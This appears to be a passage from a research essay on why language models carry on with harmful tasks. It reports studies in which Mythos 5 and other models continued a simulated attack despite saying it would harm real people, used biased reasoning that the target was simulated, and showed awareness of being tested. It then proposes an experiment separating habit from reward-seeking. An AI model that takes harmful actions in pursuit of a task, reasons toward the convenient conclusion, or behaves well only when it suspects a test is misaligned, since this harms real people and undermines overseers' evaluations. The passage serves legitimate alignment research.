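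Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. They found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether the target was real, and all of them favored the conclusion that it was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took instructions for an AI coding assistant in the person's project as a sign that the person was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers hypothesize that training favored reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion helps complete the task. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic investigated similar incidents and also found biased reasoning, along with a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

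On this account, the model generalized the behavior from training that rewarded completed tasks. The behavior need not involve a desire for reward itself, and the replays did not test for one. Habit is one possible explanation, though probably not the best, because the model is unlikely to have practiced this kind of attack often during training. But the replays cannot rule out a more general habit of finishing what it has started.

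The model's context could have had a similar effect. Every replay began with a summary of an attack already under way, and language models tend to continue patterns in their context. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same information about the target but varying how many steps of the attack the summary describes.

Like Mythos 5, five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, acted against their own stated judgment. They frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. For some of them, the gap between what they said and what they did was smaller or absent when they were asked only whether the target was real. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in a test of its alignment, so its restraint may not carry over to real use. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded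 GPT-6 Astra from their main analysis of the replays because it so often recognized that the environment was simulated.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies varied how often a model took an action while keeping the rest of its history the same. Wagner and colleagues came close in people by comparing equally rewarding options. Researchers could control the comparison more tightly with two copies of a language model.

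Both copies would first learn to write programs with single quotation marks, which work as well as double ones, by making 1,000 attempts each in which single ones scored higher. Each copy would then make 9,000 more attempts, scored by coin flip. The software would block double quotation marks for the first copy, so it would keep using single ones, like the mouse whose right-hand port was blocked. The second copy would write programs that need no quotation marks. Both copies would have the same evidence that single quotation marks score better and the same average reward, but the first would have used them at least ten times as often.

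Researchers would first measure whether the extra practice had made single quotation marks more probable. They would then choose saved copies that used single quotation marks equally often, say 95% of the time, reverse the original reward, and count how many attempts each copy needed before it used double quotation marks more often than single ones. Without this matching, some copies might switch more slowly only because they used single quotation marks more often at the start, the difference shown in the first table.

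If repetition strengthens behavior, the first copy should use single quotation marks more after the extra practice, take longer to stop using them, or both. If only reward matters, the two copies should not differ on average. Researchers could test for pursuit of reward by training more copies on documents stating that the grader now rewards double quotation marks, as Højmark and colleagues did with coding styles. A reward-seeking model should switch before it receives any new scores, however much practice it has had. Testing all the copies on unfamiliar kinds of programs would show how far the preference generalizes.

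The experiment would need many runs, because Mao and colleagues found that random rewards could produce very different results from the same starting point. It would also be worth repeating with several training methods. Cloning the forced attempts should strengthen the habit of using single quotation marks, since each attempt is an example to copy. A policy gradient that uses the average reward as its baseline should have no consistent effect, because the coin flips strengthen and weaken the habit equally. If practice still made the old behavior harder to reverse under that method, the cause would have to be something the simple equations leave out, such as clipping or the way the network shares weights between tasks.
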